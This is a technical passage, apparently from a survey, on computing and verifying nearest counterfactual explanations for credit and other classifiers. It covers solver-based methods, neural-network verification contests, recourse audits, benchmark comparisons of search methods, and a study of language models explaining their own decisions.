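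The "no" in the fifth call is a proof by cases. The lender approves an applicant only if at least one unit is on. The first unit is on only if $x$ is below 0.2, and the second only if $x$ is above 0.6. Neither condition holds between 0.406 and 0.594, so the lender rejects the infinitely many values of $x$ in that interval.

The lower limit, 0.094, is a certified lower bound, which means it has been proved that no counterfactual exists within that distance. The bound is useful even when the counterfactual came from another method. Suppose the lender had correctly told the applicant that a value of 0.19, at a distance of 0.31, would secure approval. The nearest counterfactual is between 0.094 and 0.109 away, so the lender's is between 0.201 and 0.216 farther than necessary.

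An auditor who only wants to test a reported distance can skip the bisection and call the solver once, at, say, 90% of that distance. If the solver finds a counterfactual within that range, the reported one was not the nearest. If it proves that there is none, the nearest counterfactual is more than 90% as far away as the reported one.

Karimi and colleagues tried MACE on data about incomes, credit card defaults and pretrial bail, with 500 unfavourable decisions for each combination of model, dataset and distance function. It returned a plausible counterfactual every time, and these were on average much closer than those from the other methods they tested. The average time per person depended heavily on the model:

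| Model | Average time per person, tolerance 0.001 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.3 to 11 seconds |
| Decision tree | 4 to 18 seconds |
| Random forest | 9 to 69 seconds |
| Neural network, two layers of 10 units | 79 seconds to 9.5 hours |

At a tolerance of 0.00001, the slowest setting for the network took more than 12 hours per person on average, so 500 people would take about 257 days on one processor.

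### The mixed-integer encoding of a network

A different encoding makes small networks much more manageable. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU network is already linear apart from its units, so only the units need special treatment. If the input $z$ of a unit must lie between $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive, the program needs one binary variable $b$, which is 1 when the unit is on:

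$$a \geq z, \quad a \geq 0, \quad a \leq u\,b, \quad a \leq z - l(1 - b), \quad b \in \{0, 1\}$$

When $b = 0$, the second and third constraints force the output $a$ to be zero. When $b = 1$, the first and last force it to equal $z$. The encoding is therefore exact. The unit is always off if $u$ is negative and always on if $l$ is positive, so it needs no binary variable in either case.

Solvers handle such programs by branch and bound. They first relax the problem by letting each $b$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that is quick to solve. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise the solver picks a unit, treats $b = 0$ and $b = 1$ as separate problems, and repeats the procedure on each. In the worst case, $n$ undetermined units lead to $2^n$ problems.

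Tight bounds determine more units in advance and make the relaxation more accurate for the rest. In the one-feature model, the second unit has the input $x - 0.6$, which runs from −0.6 to 0.4 when $x$ can range from 0 to 1. At the factual, its input is −0.1, so its true output is 0. But the relaxed constraints allow an output of up to 0.2 there, with $b = 0.5$, so the solver cannot rule out approval and has to branch. If the program covers only cases within 0.109 of the factual, the input runs from −0.209 to 0.009, and the relaxation allows an output of at most 0.005 at the factual. Within 0.094, both units are always off, and the bounds alone prove that there is no counterfactual.

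The quickest way to obtain bounds is interval arithmetic, which takes the worst case for each unit separately. An example in Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, shows how loose these bounds can be. Two inputs each lie between −1 and 2. One hidden unit adds them, another adds them and reverses the sign, and the output is the sum of the two units, which is always zero (the example leaves out the ReLUs). Interval arithmetic puts the first unit between −2 and 4 and the second between −4 and 2, so it puts the output between −6 and 6. This range is too wide because the two units cannot both reach their maximum for the same inputs. Linear programming, which accounts for the shared inputs, gives the correct bounds of 0 and 0 but requires solving two linear programs for every hidden unit.

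The extra work of computing tight bounds can make the whole check faster. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, looked for adversarial examples in networks that recognise handwritten digits. One network had 4,804 ReLU units, but for small changes to an image, on average only 121 of them could be either on or off. The full check took 3.5 seconds per image. When they computed the bounds on each unit's input for all possible images instead of only those near the original, the final search alone went from 0.08 seconds to 56 seconds. When they replaced each pair of bounds with a symmetric pair, $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ was the larger of the two in size, the full check took more than an hour.

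The total number of units did not predict the difficulty well. A second network with the same architecture, trained by a different method, had 546 undetermined units, compared with 121 in the first, and took 136 seconds per image.

### Three ways to run the search

Bounds are tightest close to the factual, so it makes sense to start the search there and move outwards. Mohammadi and colleagues begin with a very small distance, double it until they find a counterfactual, then bisect the last interval. In the one-feature model, starting from 1/64, this takes six calls, the same as plain bisection, and ends with the same limits of 0.094 and 0.109. However, no call has to consider cases more than 0.125 away, whereas the first call in plain bisection covered the whole range.

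They compare three variants:

| Variant | How it searches | Where the bounds apply |
|---|---|---|
| MIP-SAT | Uses the bounds to find units that are always on or always off, removes the "or" from their formulas, and gives the simplified formula to an SMT solver | The current distance interval |
| MIP-EXP | Uses a mixed-integer program to push the model's score towards the other decision, and stops as soon as the decision changes | The current distance interval |
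| MIP-OBJ | Requires the other decision and minimises the distance directly, in a single mixed-integer program | The full range of distances |

In MIP-EXP, a "no" means that even the best score in the interval is on the wrong side of the threshold. MIP-OBJ needs no outer loop, so it is simpler, but its bounds are looser because they must hold for every possible distance. The solver stops when the best distance it has found is within the tolerance of the lower limit it has proved.

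On networks with two layers of 10 units, all three were significantly faster than MACE. MIP-SAT and MACE ran out of time on some cases, and the comparison includes only the cases that every method finished, so it probably understates the gap. MIP-OBJ was also faster than DiCE, the gradient-based method of Mothilal and colleagues, which offers no guarantee about distance. On larger networks, the two pure mixed-integer variants were no longer faster than DiCE on some datasets, but their counterfactuals remained much closer.

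### Exact methods for tree ensembles

A tree ensemble has no useful gradient, but its score can change only at the thresholds in its trees, which makes it suitable for exact methods. Suppose another invented lender uses three small trees. Each adds a point if its condition holds and subtracts one if it does not, and the lender approves anyone with a positive total:

- Tree 1: income is above £35,000.
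- Tree 2: savings are above £10,000.
- Tree 3: income is above £33,000 and savings are above £6,000.

An applicant with an income of £32,000 and savings of £4,000 has −3 points. The first two trees have two leaves each and the third has three, which makes 12 combinations of leaves. Four of these are impossible, such as those that need an income both above £35,000 and at most £33,000. Only three of the other eight lead to approval. With the same feature ranges as before, their closest points are:

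| Income just above | Savings just above | Range-normalised distance |
|---|---|---|
| £33,000 | £10,000 | 0.025 |
| £35,000 | £6,000 | 0.035 |
| £35,000 | £10,000 | 0.045 |

The first is the nearest counterfactual, and the list proves it because it leaves nothing out.

A hundred trees with a thousand leaves each have too many combinations of leaves to list, but a mixed-integer program can represent them compactly. It has one binary variable for each leaf, 100,000 in all, and one for each threshold. Its constraints select exactly one leaf per tree, make each selected leaf agree with the thresholds on its path, and keep the thresholds consistent, so that an income above £35,000 is also above £33,000. They also require the selected leaves to add up to an approval. The solver minimises the distance under these constraints, using branch and bound to rule out large groups of combinations without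 checking each one. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, which contains the hardness proof based on 3-SAT, also uses such a program to find the nearest case exactly.

The worst case is still hard, but MACE takes about a minute or less on average for random forests, so ordinary ensembles may be manageable. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that current tools may be unable to handle even a single decision tree if it is encoded naively.

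### Verifiers that give only lower bounds

Some verifiers leave out the branching and only compute bounds on the model's score over all cases within a given distance. If even the upper bound means rejection, they have proved that no counterfactual exists within that distance. Otherwise the question remains open, because the bound may be too loose. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, interval arithmetic could not prove that the output stays below 1, although the output is always zero.

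These verifiers are called incomplete, while a complete verifier settles every question given enough time. An incomplete verifier can still certify a lower bound, which is the largest distance for which its proof succeeds. This bound is always valid, but it may be far below the true distance. Tjeng and colleagues compared several incomplete verifiers with exact answers on small digit-recognition networks. With distance measured by the largest change to any pixel, the best certified lower bound was less than half the true minimum distance.

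A loose lower bound makes the check much less informative. Suppose the true distance is 0.10, a search method reports 0.12, and an incomplete verifier certifies a lower bound of 0.05. The overshoot is 0.02, but the auditor can conclude only that it is at most 0.07. Even so, an auditor with such a bound for every rejected person can bound the error in a comparison between groups.

### How large a model can be

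The best evidence of what verifiers can currently do comes from an annual contest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. For each problem, a verifier must determine within a time limit whether any input in a given region makes a network break a stated rule. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, finding a violation in 1,182 and proving that none existed in 1,982.

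The contest also included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which searches for violations by gradient and then tries to prove the rule from bounds alone. It found 1,007 violations, not far behind the winner, but completed only 544 proofs. It ran without a graphics processor, which may account for some of the gap. Still, the results fit the theory that finding a counterfactual is often easy, while proving that there is none usually takes more than bounds.

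The benchmark closest in size to a lender's model uses networks with 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 units. It accounts for 1,080 of the track's problems, each with a 20-second limit. The winner failed on only 209 problems in the whole track, so it solved at least 871 of these. This is much faster than MACE, which needed hours for 20 units, although the two tasks are not identical.

The largest network had 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems involved it, so the overall success rate is almost no guide to models of that size. Image classifiers of moderate size can still be difficult to verify. Ladner and colleagues include results for six networks trained to make verification easier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 problems, and on 14% of those for the hardest network.

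It is risky to apply these results directly to counterfactuals. Many of the contest's problems concern very small regions around an input, whereas a proof that a counterfactual is the nearest must cover a region that extends almost to the decision boundary. As the region grows, more units become undetermined.

The other difference is the shape of the region. Most of the problems use a box, in which each feature varies independently within its own interval. A box matches a distance that counts only the largest single change, but not an L1 distance, which adds up the changes. A proof for the box still gives a certified lower bound for L1, though often a weak one. For example, if the decision stays the same whenever each feature changes by at most 0.05 of its range, then no counterfactual can have a range-normalised L1 distance of 0.05 or less, because that would require every individual change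 to be at most 0.05.

A verifier can also produce counterfactuals without showing that they are the nearest. In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) go through an input's features one at a time. At each step they use a verifier to check whether changing the current feature and those already found irrelevant, all within a fixed limit, could alter the prediction. If not, they add the feature to the irrelevant ones. If so, the verifier returns a counterfactual. It is valid and within the limit, but the procedure doesn't rule out a closer one.

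### Conditions on the proof

All the methods so far need the model's weights or trees, which banks rarely publish. An outsider who can only submit cases and read the decisions cannot write the formula.

Even with full access, the answer is exact only to within the tolerance. For the original invented lender, a tolerance of 0.001 in the range-normalised distance corresponds to £100 of income. This hardly matters to someone who needs another £8,000, but it might to someone who narrowly missed approval.

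Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers' proofs assume exact real numbers, while the deployed model calculates with limited precision. Their results can differ very near the boundary, where nearest counterfactuals lie. Earlier editions of the contest accepted violations that met the conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove that no violation existed while another received credit for finding one. In 2026, the organisers required the input to meet its conditions exactly. They still gave full points if the output missed its condition by up to 0.0001, but did not let such a near miss overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem. An auditor should at least run the deployed model on any counterfactual that a solver returns.

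Solvers tolerate small numerical errors, which loose bounds can magnify. Suppose a solver accepts 0.00001 as zero for $b$. If the upper bound $u$ is 100,000, the constraint $a \leq u\,b$ then allows a unit that should be off to have an output of 1. Mohammadi and colleagues reported numerical instability as their networks became larger, but did not investigate its cause. Their methods should in theory return a counterfactual for everyone, but in tests with increasingly deep networks on the bail data, average coverage was 99.1% for MIP-OBJ and 93.7% for MIP-EXP. Some distances were also too large. The researchers suggest running both methods and comparing the results.

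Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 contest, the winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid example, while the tool in fourth place gave 94. Running the model on the example easily exposes a false "yes", but a false "no" may go unnoticed. In the long term, the organisers aim to require tools to supply a proof with every "no", so that separate software could check it.

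A correct proof applies only to the chosen distance and constraints. For a random forest trained on the income data, Karimi and colleagues found that the nearest counterfactual under the L1 distance changed the person's age in 20% of cases. When they ruled out any change in age, the distance for those people roughly doubled on average. Both sets of distances were provably minimal to within the tolerance, but the first relied on changes in age, which people cannot choose to make.

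### Proofs that no recourse exists

The same kind of reasoning can show that a person has no way to obtain approval. This requires showing that no case in $\mathcal{A}(x^{F})$, the set of cases the person could reach, is approved, whatever its distance.

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, answer this question by listing every case a person can reach and running the model on each. Their smallest example has two yes-or-no features, which record whether the applicant has applied for a loan before and whether they are at least 60. Both can change from no to yes but never back, so an applicant with two yeses cannot reach any other case, and a rejection is permanent. The example's data include 42 such people, and the most accurate classifier rejects them all, although 15 of them would repay.

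To build the list, the method repeatedly solves a mixed-integer program for the smallest change, records the result and excludes it from the next round. It saves time by handling unconnected groups of features separately. If three such groups have 10, 4 and 5 reachable combinations, the program has to find only those 19, and combining them across groups gives all 200 reachable cases. The method works for any model and needs only the model's decisions, not its weights. But the features must be discrete, because a continuous feature would have infinitely many values to test.

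Sometimes no queries to the model are needed to prove that a person has recourse. Suppose the data include 1,000 people who repaid their loans, and the applicant could reach the feature values of 80 of them. A model that rejected every case the applicant could reach would reject all 80, or 8% of those who repaid. So any model that wrongly rejects fewer than 8% of the people who repaid must approve at least one case the applicant can reach.

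Kothari and colleagues applied their method to three credit datasets, after dividing continuous features into bands. They imposed only constraints that hold for everyone, such as that a longer account history also makes a person older. These are the shares of rejected people with no recourse:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity loans | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
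| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the FICO data, a lender could have given more people recourse, with almost no loss of accuracy, by choosing the boosted trees over the random forest.

A failed search does not provide such a proof. On the FICO data, DiCE found no counterfactual for 42.7% of the people the boosted trees rejected, but about half of them did have recourse. Simplified constraints cause the opposite error. A method for linear models appeared to find recourse for about 99% of the people logistic regression rejected on the same data, when the only constraints were that some features must be whole numbers and some can never decrease. Under the full set of constraints, 22.2% had no recourse.

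A finding that a person has no recourse is more conclusive than a finding that they do. If a person has no recourse under constraints that apply to everyone, adding constraints from that person's own circumstances cannot create any. If the method does find recourse, those circumstances may still rule it out. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using such an audit to flag harmful models, not to certify that a model is safe.

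Their method checks one person at a time, so it can miss kinds of people who are absent from the data. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead look for regions of feature space in which nobody has recourse, and they need no data about individuals to do so. They describe each region by an upper and lower limit on every feature, which makes it easy for a developer to understand.

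The proof relies on Farkas' lemma, which says that a set of linear inequalities $Ax \leq b$ has no solution exactly when some non-negative weights $y$ combine them into the contradiction $0 \leq -1$, with $A^{\top}y = 0$ and $b^{\top}y = -1$. For example, $x \leq 2$ and $-x \leq -3$ cannot both be true, because adding them gives $0 \leq -1$. Both weights here are 1, and anyone can check the sum. The method searches for the largest region and its weights at the same time.

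Discrete features complicate this, because each combination of their values may need its own set of weights. Lawless and colleagues prove that many discrete features can be treated as continuous. This left at most four combinations for each of the datasets and constraints in Kothari and colleagues' study. Their method takes seconds on real datasets but works only for linear classifiers.

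## How far from the nearest counterfactual do ordinary search methods land?

In published tests, the average error of ordinary search methods ranges from almost nothing to a factor of more than four. Researchers can measure this error only where they can find the exact nearest counterfactual, so most of the evidence comes from tree ensembles, small neural networks and tables short enough to list in full. If the nearest counterfactual is 0.04 away and a method returns one 0.08 away, one paper might report an overshoot of 0.04, another a ratio of 2, and another a 50% improvement from using the exact answer.

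### MACE against three older methods

Karimi and colleagues compared MACE, their solver-based method, with three older ones on the same three datasets: Adult (income data, 12 features), Credit (credit card data, 14 features) and COMPAS (bail data, five features).

The simplest method searches the data for the closest person who got the other decision. Feature Tweaking searches the individual trees of a forest for changes that might alter the forest's decision. Actionable Recourse solves a mixed-integer program for linear models.

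MACE's counterfactuals were closer than the older methods' by an average of 70.2% on Adult, 75.4% on Credit and 21.1% on COMPAS, so the older methods' counterfactuals were on average at least 3.4, 4.1 and 1.3 times as far away. A plain average of the paper's detailed results nearly reproduces the Adult and Credit percentages but gives about 14% for COMPAS, so the 21.1% may be too high.

The averages hide large differences between the rivals. These are MACE's improvements under the L1 distance, with a tolerance of 0.00001:

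| Model | Compared with | Adult | Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Closest observed case | 81% | 96% | 5% |
| Decision tree | Feature Tweaking | – | 97% | 55% |
| Random forest | Closest observed case | 82% | 97% | 6% |
| Random forest | Feature Tweaking | – | 96% | 28% |
| Logistic regression | Closest observed case | 93% | 82% | 6% |
| Logistic regression | Actionable Recourse | 5% | 42% | 10% |
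| Neural network | Closest observed case | 93% | 96% | 3% |

A dash means the method found no counterfactuals. Feature Tweaking never returned a counterfactual whose values all had the right type and range, so the researchers modified it to correct its candidates. The modified version still found none for Adult. Its 97% gap on the Credit tree is striking because the nearest counterfactual for a single tree is easy to compute.

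Actionable Recourse looks nearly exact on Adult, but it covered only 18% of the people there. When the researchers measured distance by the largest single change, MACE's improvement on Adult rose to 91%, but that figure is based on only two people out of 500 (0.4% coverage).

### The closest observed case

The closest observed case did well on COMPAS because the data contain almost every kind of person the model can distinguish. Apart from the number of prior offences, the features are age group, which has three values, and race, sex and degree of charge, which have two each. That makes only 24 combinations for 5,278 people, an average of about 220 people per combination, so someone in the data usually matches the nearest counterfactual almost exactly.

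Adult and Credit have many more people, but not nearly enough to fill their feature spaces. Suppose 30,000 cases form an even grid in a cube with sides of length 1. Neighbours are 0.006 apart with two features, 0.13 with five and 0.48 with 14. Halving the 14-feature spacing would take 16,384 times as many cases. Real people cluster, so their neighbours are closer than this, but a neighbour will still usually differ in several features that don't affect the decision.

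In the original example of an invented lender, the applicant has an income of £32,000 and savings of £4,000. Suppose the closest approved person in the data has an income of £35,000, savings of £24,000 and the same number of open loans. The range-normalised distance between them is 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08, twice the true minimum of 0.04.

*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) starts from such a person and copies their feature values into the factual instance, one at a time. Here, copying the savings alone brings the applicant to 34 points, enough for approval, at a distance of 0.05. This reduces the overshoot from 0.04 to 0.01 but doesn't eliminate it, because the method can only use the other person's values and nobody in this example has exactly £20,000 in savings.

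Brughmans and colleagues compared their method with six others on 40 datasets, but left out MACE because of its running time and its restrictions on encoding categories. Their results can therefore show which method came closest, but not how far any was from the nearest counterfactual.

Constraints leave even fewer observed cases to choose from. On Adult, with a random forest and the L1 distance, the closest observed case had a different age for 92% of people. When Karimi and colleagues required the same age, the distance to the closest observed case rose by an average of 246% for those people. MACE's distances only doubled, because it could choose any values for the other features.

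### When an exact method was not exact enough

MACE's answers were sometimes far from the nearest counterfactual in relative terms. For the Credit decision tree under the L1 distance, its improvement over the closest observed case was 66% at a tolerance of 0.001 and 96% at 0.00001. Since the baseline was the same, MACE's distances fell from about 34% of the baseline's to about 4%. Its answers at the looser tolerance were therefore roughly eight times as far away as those at the tighter one. For the random forest, the improvement rose from 61% to 97%.

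This does not contradict the guarantee, which holds only to within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the true minimum distance is $\delta^{*}$, the ratio to it can be as high as

$$\frac{\delta^{*} + \varepsilon}{\delta^{*}} = 1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta^{*}}$$

With a tolerance of 0.001, the worst possible ratio is 1.01 for someone whose true distance is 0.1, but 11 for someone whose true distance is 0.0001. Many people in the Credit data must have been extremely close to the boundary, probably because the data include amounts of money with very wide ranges and a tree can place its thresholds just beside a person's values. On Adult, the same change in tolerance raised the improvement for the tree only from 80% to 81%.

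Karimi and colleagues warn that a very fine tolerance can produce advice to change an account balance by a few dollars, which might reduce trust. They attribute such advice to the classifier, not the search. But reporting ratios or percentages requires a tolerance that is small compared with the distances. One solution is to continue the bisection until the upper limit is within, say, 5% of the certified lower bound. This adds relatively little time, since the average time per person for the Credit tree rose only from 7.6 to 18.5 seconds at the tighter tolerance.

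Khouna, Emine and colleagues used the looser setting, 0.001, as recently as 2026, when they compared MACE with three other exact methods in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*.

### Gradient searches on neural networks

Karimi and colleagues did not include a gradient search among the baselines for their neural network. Mohammadi and colleagues compared their mixed-integer methods with DiCE, which follows gradients, using 500 people per dataset and a network with two layers of 10 units. They turned off DiCE's option to return several different counterfactuals so that the search would focus on finding a close one. Its distances were still somewhat larger than the minimum, and it found no counterfactual for two of the 500 people in the Adult data.

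The gap was wider for larger networks, and DiCE's average coverage fell to between 96% and 98% as the networks became deeper. These tests used only 50 people per network and left out anyone for whom one of the methods failed. They also used DiCE's default settings, so tuning them might have narrowed the gap.

A strong gradient search can do much better. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was designed to find very close adversarial examples, on a network with 72 hidden units that recognises handwritten digits. They ran 90 searches, trying to turn each of ten images into each of the nine other digits. They then used a solver to look for closer examples by bisection, with a tolerance of 0.001. They repeated the test on a "hardened" copy of the network, which they had trained on adversarial examples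 to make it more robust.

| Network | Distance | Searches the solver finished | Attack's average distance | Average minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Largest change to a pixel | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Hardened | Largest change to a pixel | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Hardened | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

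Carlini and colleagues disregard the second row because the solver finished so few searches. In the other rows, the attack usually seems close to the minimum, but these rows also leave out the searches that ran out of time. On the ordinary network, those were mostly cases where the attack had to make larger changes. Including them lowers the first figure from 11.6% to 6.0%, but 6.0% is an underestimate because the calculation uses the best example found before the time limit in place of the minimum.

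Some individual errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the distance the attack found, because the gradient at first led away from the nearest example and the attack settled in a worse local minimum. A small initial step in the right direction fixed the problem, but random initial steps did not help much. Repeating a search from random starting points may therefore give the same wrong answer each time and make it look reliable.

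### Random forests

The best recent comparisons use tree ensembles, for which exact methods have become fast. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) divide a forest's feature space into boxes with a single decision each, and index the boxes to quickly find the nearest one with the other decision. They use this index to measure the errors of four ordinary methods on forests of 100 trees, with 1,000 cases per forest and five repetitions.

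One of the four was Feature Tweaking. Another, LIRE, considers only the regions that contain training data. EECE combines the two approaches. The last was a version of DiCE that samples at random instead of following gradients. The table shows the ratio of each method's distance to the minimum, with the share of cases in which it failed to find a valid counterfactual in brackets:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | LIRE | EECE | DiCE | Feature Tweaking |
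|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 6 categorical | 1.1 (0%) | 1.0 (0%) | 1.0 (15%) | 1.0 (41%) |
| FICO credit | 10,459 | 10 categorical | 1.3 (0%) | 1.3 (0%) | 1.3 (17%) | 1.0 (63%) |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 9 ordered scores | 2.3 (0%) | 1.2 (0%) | 2.8 (2%) | 1.6 (93%) |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 numerical | 2.4 (0%) | 1.1 (0%) | 4.4 (1%) | 3.2 (79%) |
| Wheat seeds | 210 | 7 numerical | 3.4 (0%) | 2.3 (0%) | 4.8 (1%) | 1.9 (79%) |

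The ratios cover only valid counterfactuals, so they make Feature Tweaking look better than it is. On the FICO data, the counterfactuals it found were almost as close as possible, but it found none for 63% of the cases.

Speed is no longer a good reason to accept such errors, at least for forests of this size. Khouna and colleagues' method took between 0.2 seconds and about nine minutes to prepare each forest, then at most 45 seconds for all 1,000 cases. Even including preparation, it was faster than DiCE on every dataset.

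The other 2026 study, *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, states that ordinary methods for these models are regularly wrong by a factor of more than ten. None of the averages in the table is that large, so this figure may apply to other forests or to individual cases.

### Disagreement about a single case

Four examples from the breast cancer data show what these ratios mean for an explanation. Each case has nine scores for a sample of cells, and the distance is the total change in those scores.

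| Case | Minimum | EECE | LIRE | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 20 | 22 |

In three of the four cases, Feature Tweaking's answer did not change the decision at all.

The methods differ in the reasons they suggest for a prediction as well as in the distance of their counterfactuals. In case 3, the nearest counterfactual lowers four scores by one point each, including those for uniformity of cell size and normal nucleoli, and leaves the score for bare nuclei at 10. LIRE cuts the bare nuclei score to 2 and DiCE cuts it to 1, and both raise the scores for uniformity of cell size and normal nucleoli. A doctor who saw only one of these counterfactuals would get a very different impression of what the model had relied on, depending on which one it was.

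However, two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because several counterfactuals can tie for nearest and even a perfect search has to choose between them. In case 1, two exact methods returned different counterfactuals, both at a distance of 8. One raised the score for normal nucleoli by two points. The other left that score unchanged and raised the score for uniformity of cell shape by two points more than the first did.

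### Language models explaining themselves

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* tested whether seven language models could explain their own decisions by giving the nearest counterfactual. The researchers built three tables small enough to list every possible case. One had 1,920 combinations of age and education, and the models had to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. The other two had four features each and covered house prices (1,600 cases) and heart disease (1,936 cases).

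Each model first gave a decision for every case in a table. This revealed its whole decision boundary, so the researchers could find the true nearest counterfactual by looking it up. They then asked the model for a counterfactual to each decision, at first with no further conditions. In a separate test, they asked for the smallest change that would alter the decision, and explained how to calculate Gower distance. These are averages over the seven models:

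| Table | Request | Valid | Overshoot when valid | Exactly nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any counterfactual | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | Any counterfactual | 96% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | Any counterfactual | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

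Gower distance runs from 0 to 1, so an overshoot of 0.36 is more than a third of the greatest possible distance. When not asked for a small change, the models often chose extreme values. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most answers stopped short of the boundary. The overshoots in those rows are misleadingly small because they cover only the valid answers, and a tiny change is most likely to be valid for a case that was already near the boundary.

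Neither poor arithmetic nor an unstable decision boundary explains the failures. The reasoning models could pick the closest of four cases at least 98% of the time. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91% of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under every wording.

A better explanation is that the models did not try to predict their own decisions. In 30 of its reasoning transcripts, DeepSeek-R1 70B never considered how it would judge the new case. Explicitly instructing it to do so raised its validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%, and its overshoot rose too. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better on the same test.

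### What goes with a large overshoot

The number of features is, on its own, a weak predictor of how far from the nearest counterfactual a search lands. Errors were much smaller on the FICO data than on the wheat data, even though the FICO data have more features. The attack on the digit network could change 784 pixels and still usually landed close to the minimum. In the language-model study, the average overshoot for an unrestricted request was nearly three times as large with four features as with two, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

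Data density and feature type seem to matter more. In the forest experiments, errors were small on the two datasets with thousands of rows and only categorical features, and largest on the two with a few hundred rows and only numerical features. These datasets are not enough to separate the two influences, but both are plausible. With few rows, methods that rely on training data have less information to use. With numerical features, the true distance can be tiny, so a small absolute error can produce a large ratio. When all features are categorical, the nearest counterfactual must change at least one whole category, which limits how large the ratio can be.

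A more complex model can increase or reduce a search method's error. When Khouna, Ferry and Vidal increased the number of trees from 5 to 100 on the diabetes data, LIRE's ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.4, while DiCE's fell from 5.8 to 4.4. Feature Tweaking's failure rate rose from 56% to 79%. This method considers each tree separately, and changing one tree's output is less likely to change the forest's decision when more trees vote.

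The search method makes a large difference, but no method is best in every case. *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data* (Mazzine and Martens, 2021) compared ten methods on 22 datasets, using neural networks with one hidden layer. It found that the best choice depended on the dataset, the model, the measure of quality and the individual case. The original papers for these methods had each used between one and four datasets, too few to show this pattern.

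An auditor cannot correct for overshoot by dividing every reported distance by a method's average ratio, because overshoot also depends on the individual case. Carlini and colleagues found that when their attack did badly at turning an image into one digit, it often did badly at turning that image into other digits too. For one image on the hardened network, the true minimum was between 21% and 47% below the attack's distance. In the four breast cancer cases, DiCE's ratios were 1.5, 4, 3.75 and 2.4. Dividing by their average of 2.9 would give about half the true distance for the first person and almost 1.4 times the true distance for the second.

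## What can be checked with only queries and gradients?

A method's error for a particular person can differ from its average error, so an auditor has to check each reported distance separately. Many auditors have no solver that can handle the model, or no access to its weights. They may still be able to submit cases and read the decisions, and sometimes the model's scores and their gradients. With these, an auditor can often show that a reported distance is too large. To prove that a counterfactual is the nearest, the auditor must also know something about the model as a whole, such as a limit on how fast its score can change.

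### Confirming the decision

The auditor starts by running the model on the reported counterfactual to check that the decision changes, because some search methods often return cases that do not change it. *CARLA* (2021), which introduces a software library for comparing such methods, reports how often each succeeded on a small neural network. On the Adult income data, the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues succeeded for 50% of people, and a version of Actionable Recourse adapted to nonlinear models succeeded for 28%. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the adapted version succeeded for 7%.

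The auditor should query the model with the exact values the applicant will read. If the search found that savings of £20,450 would be enough but the letter rounds this to £20,000, the model may still reject the applicant at the rounded figure.

A changed decision proves that the counterfactual is valid for this version of the model. It also proves that the reported distance is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual.

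### Bisecting the line back to the factual

The model rejects the factual and approves the counterfactual, so the decision must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The auditor queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends get different decisions, and repeats. Ten queries locate a decision change to within a thousandth of the line's length. Features that take only whole numbers or categories must stay fixed or move in whole steps.

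Searching for a closer boundary point can shorten the distance considerably. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) describes an attack on an image classifier that could move up to 0.5 from the original image and found an adversarial example at 0.494. The line between the two images crossed the boundary much closer to the original. A direct search for the closest boundary point found one at 0.178, in a slightly different direction.

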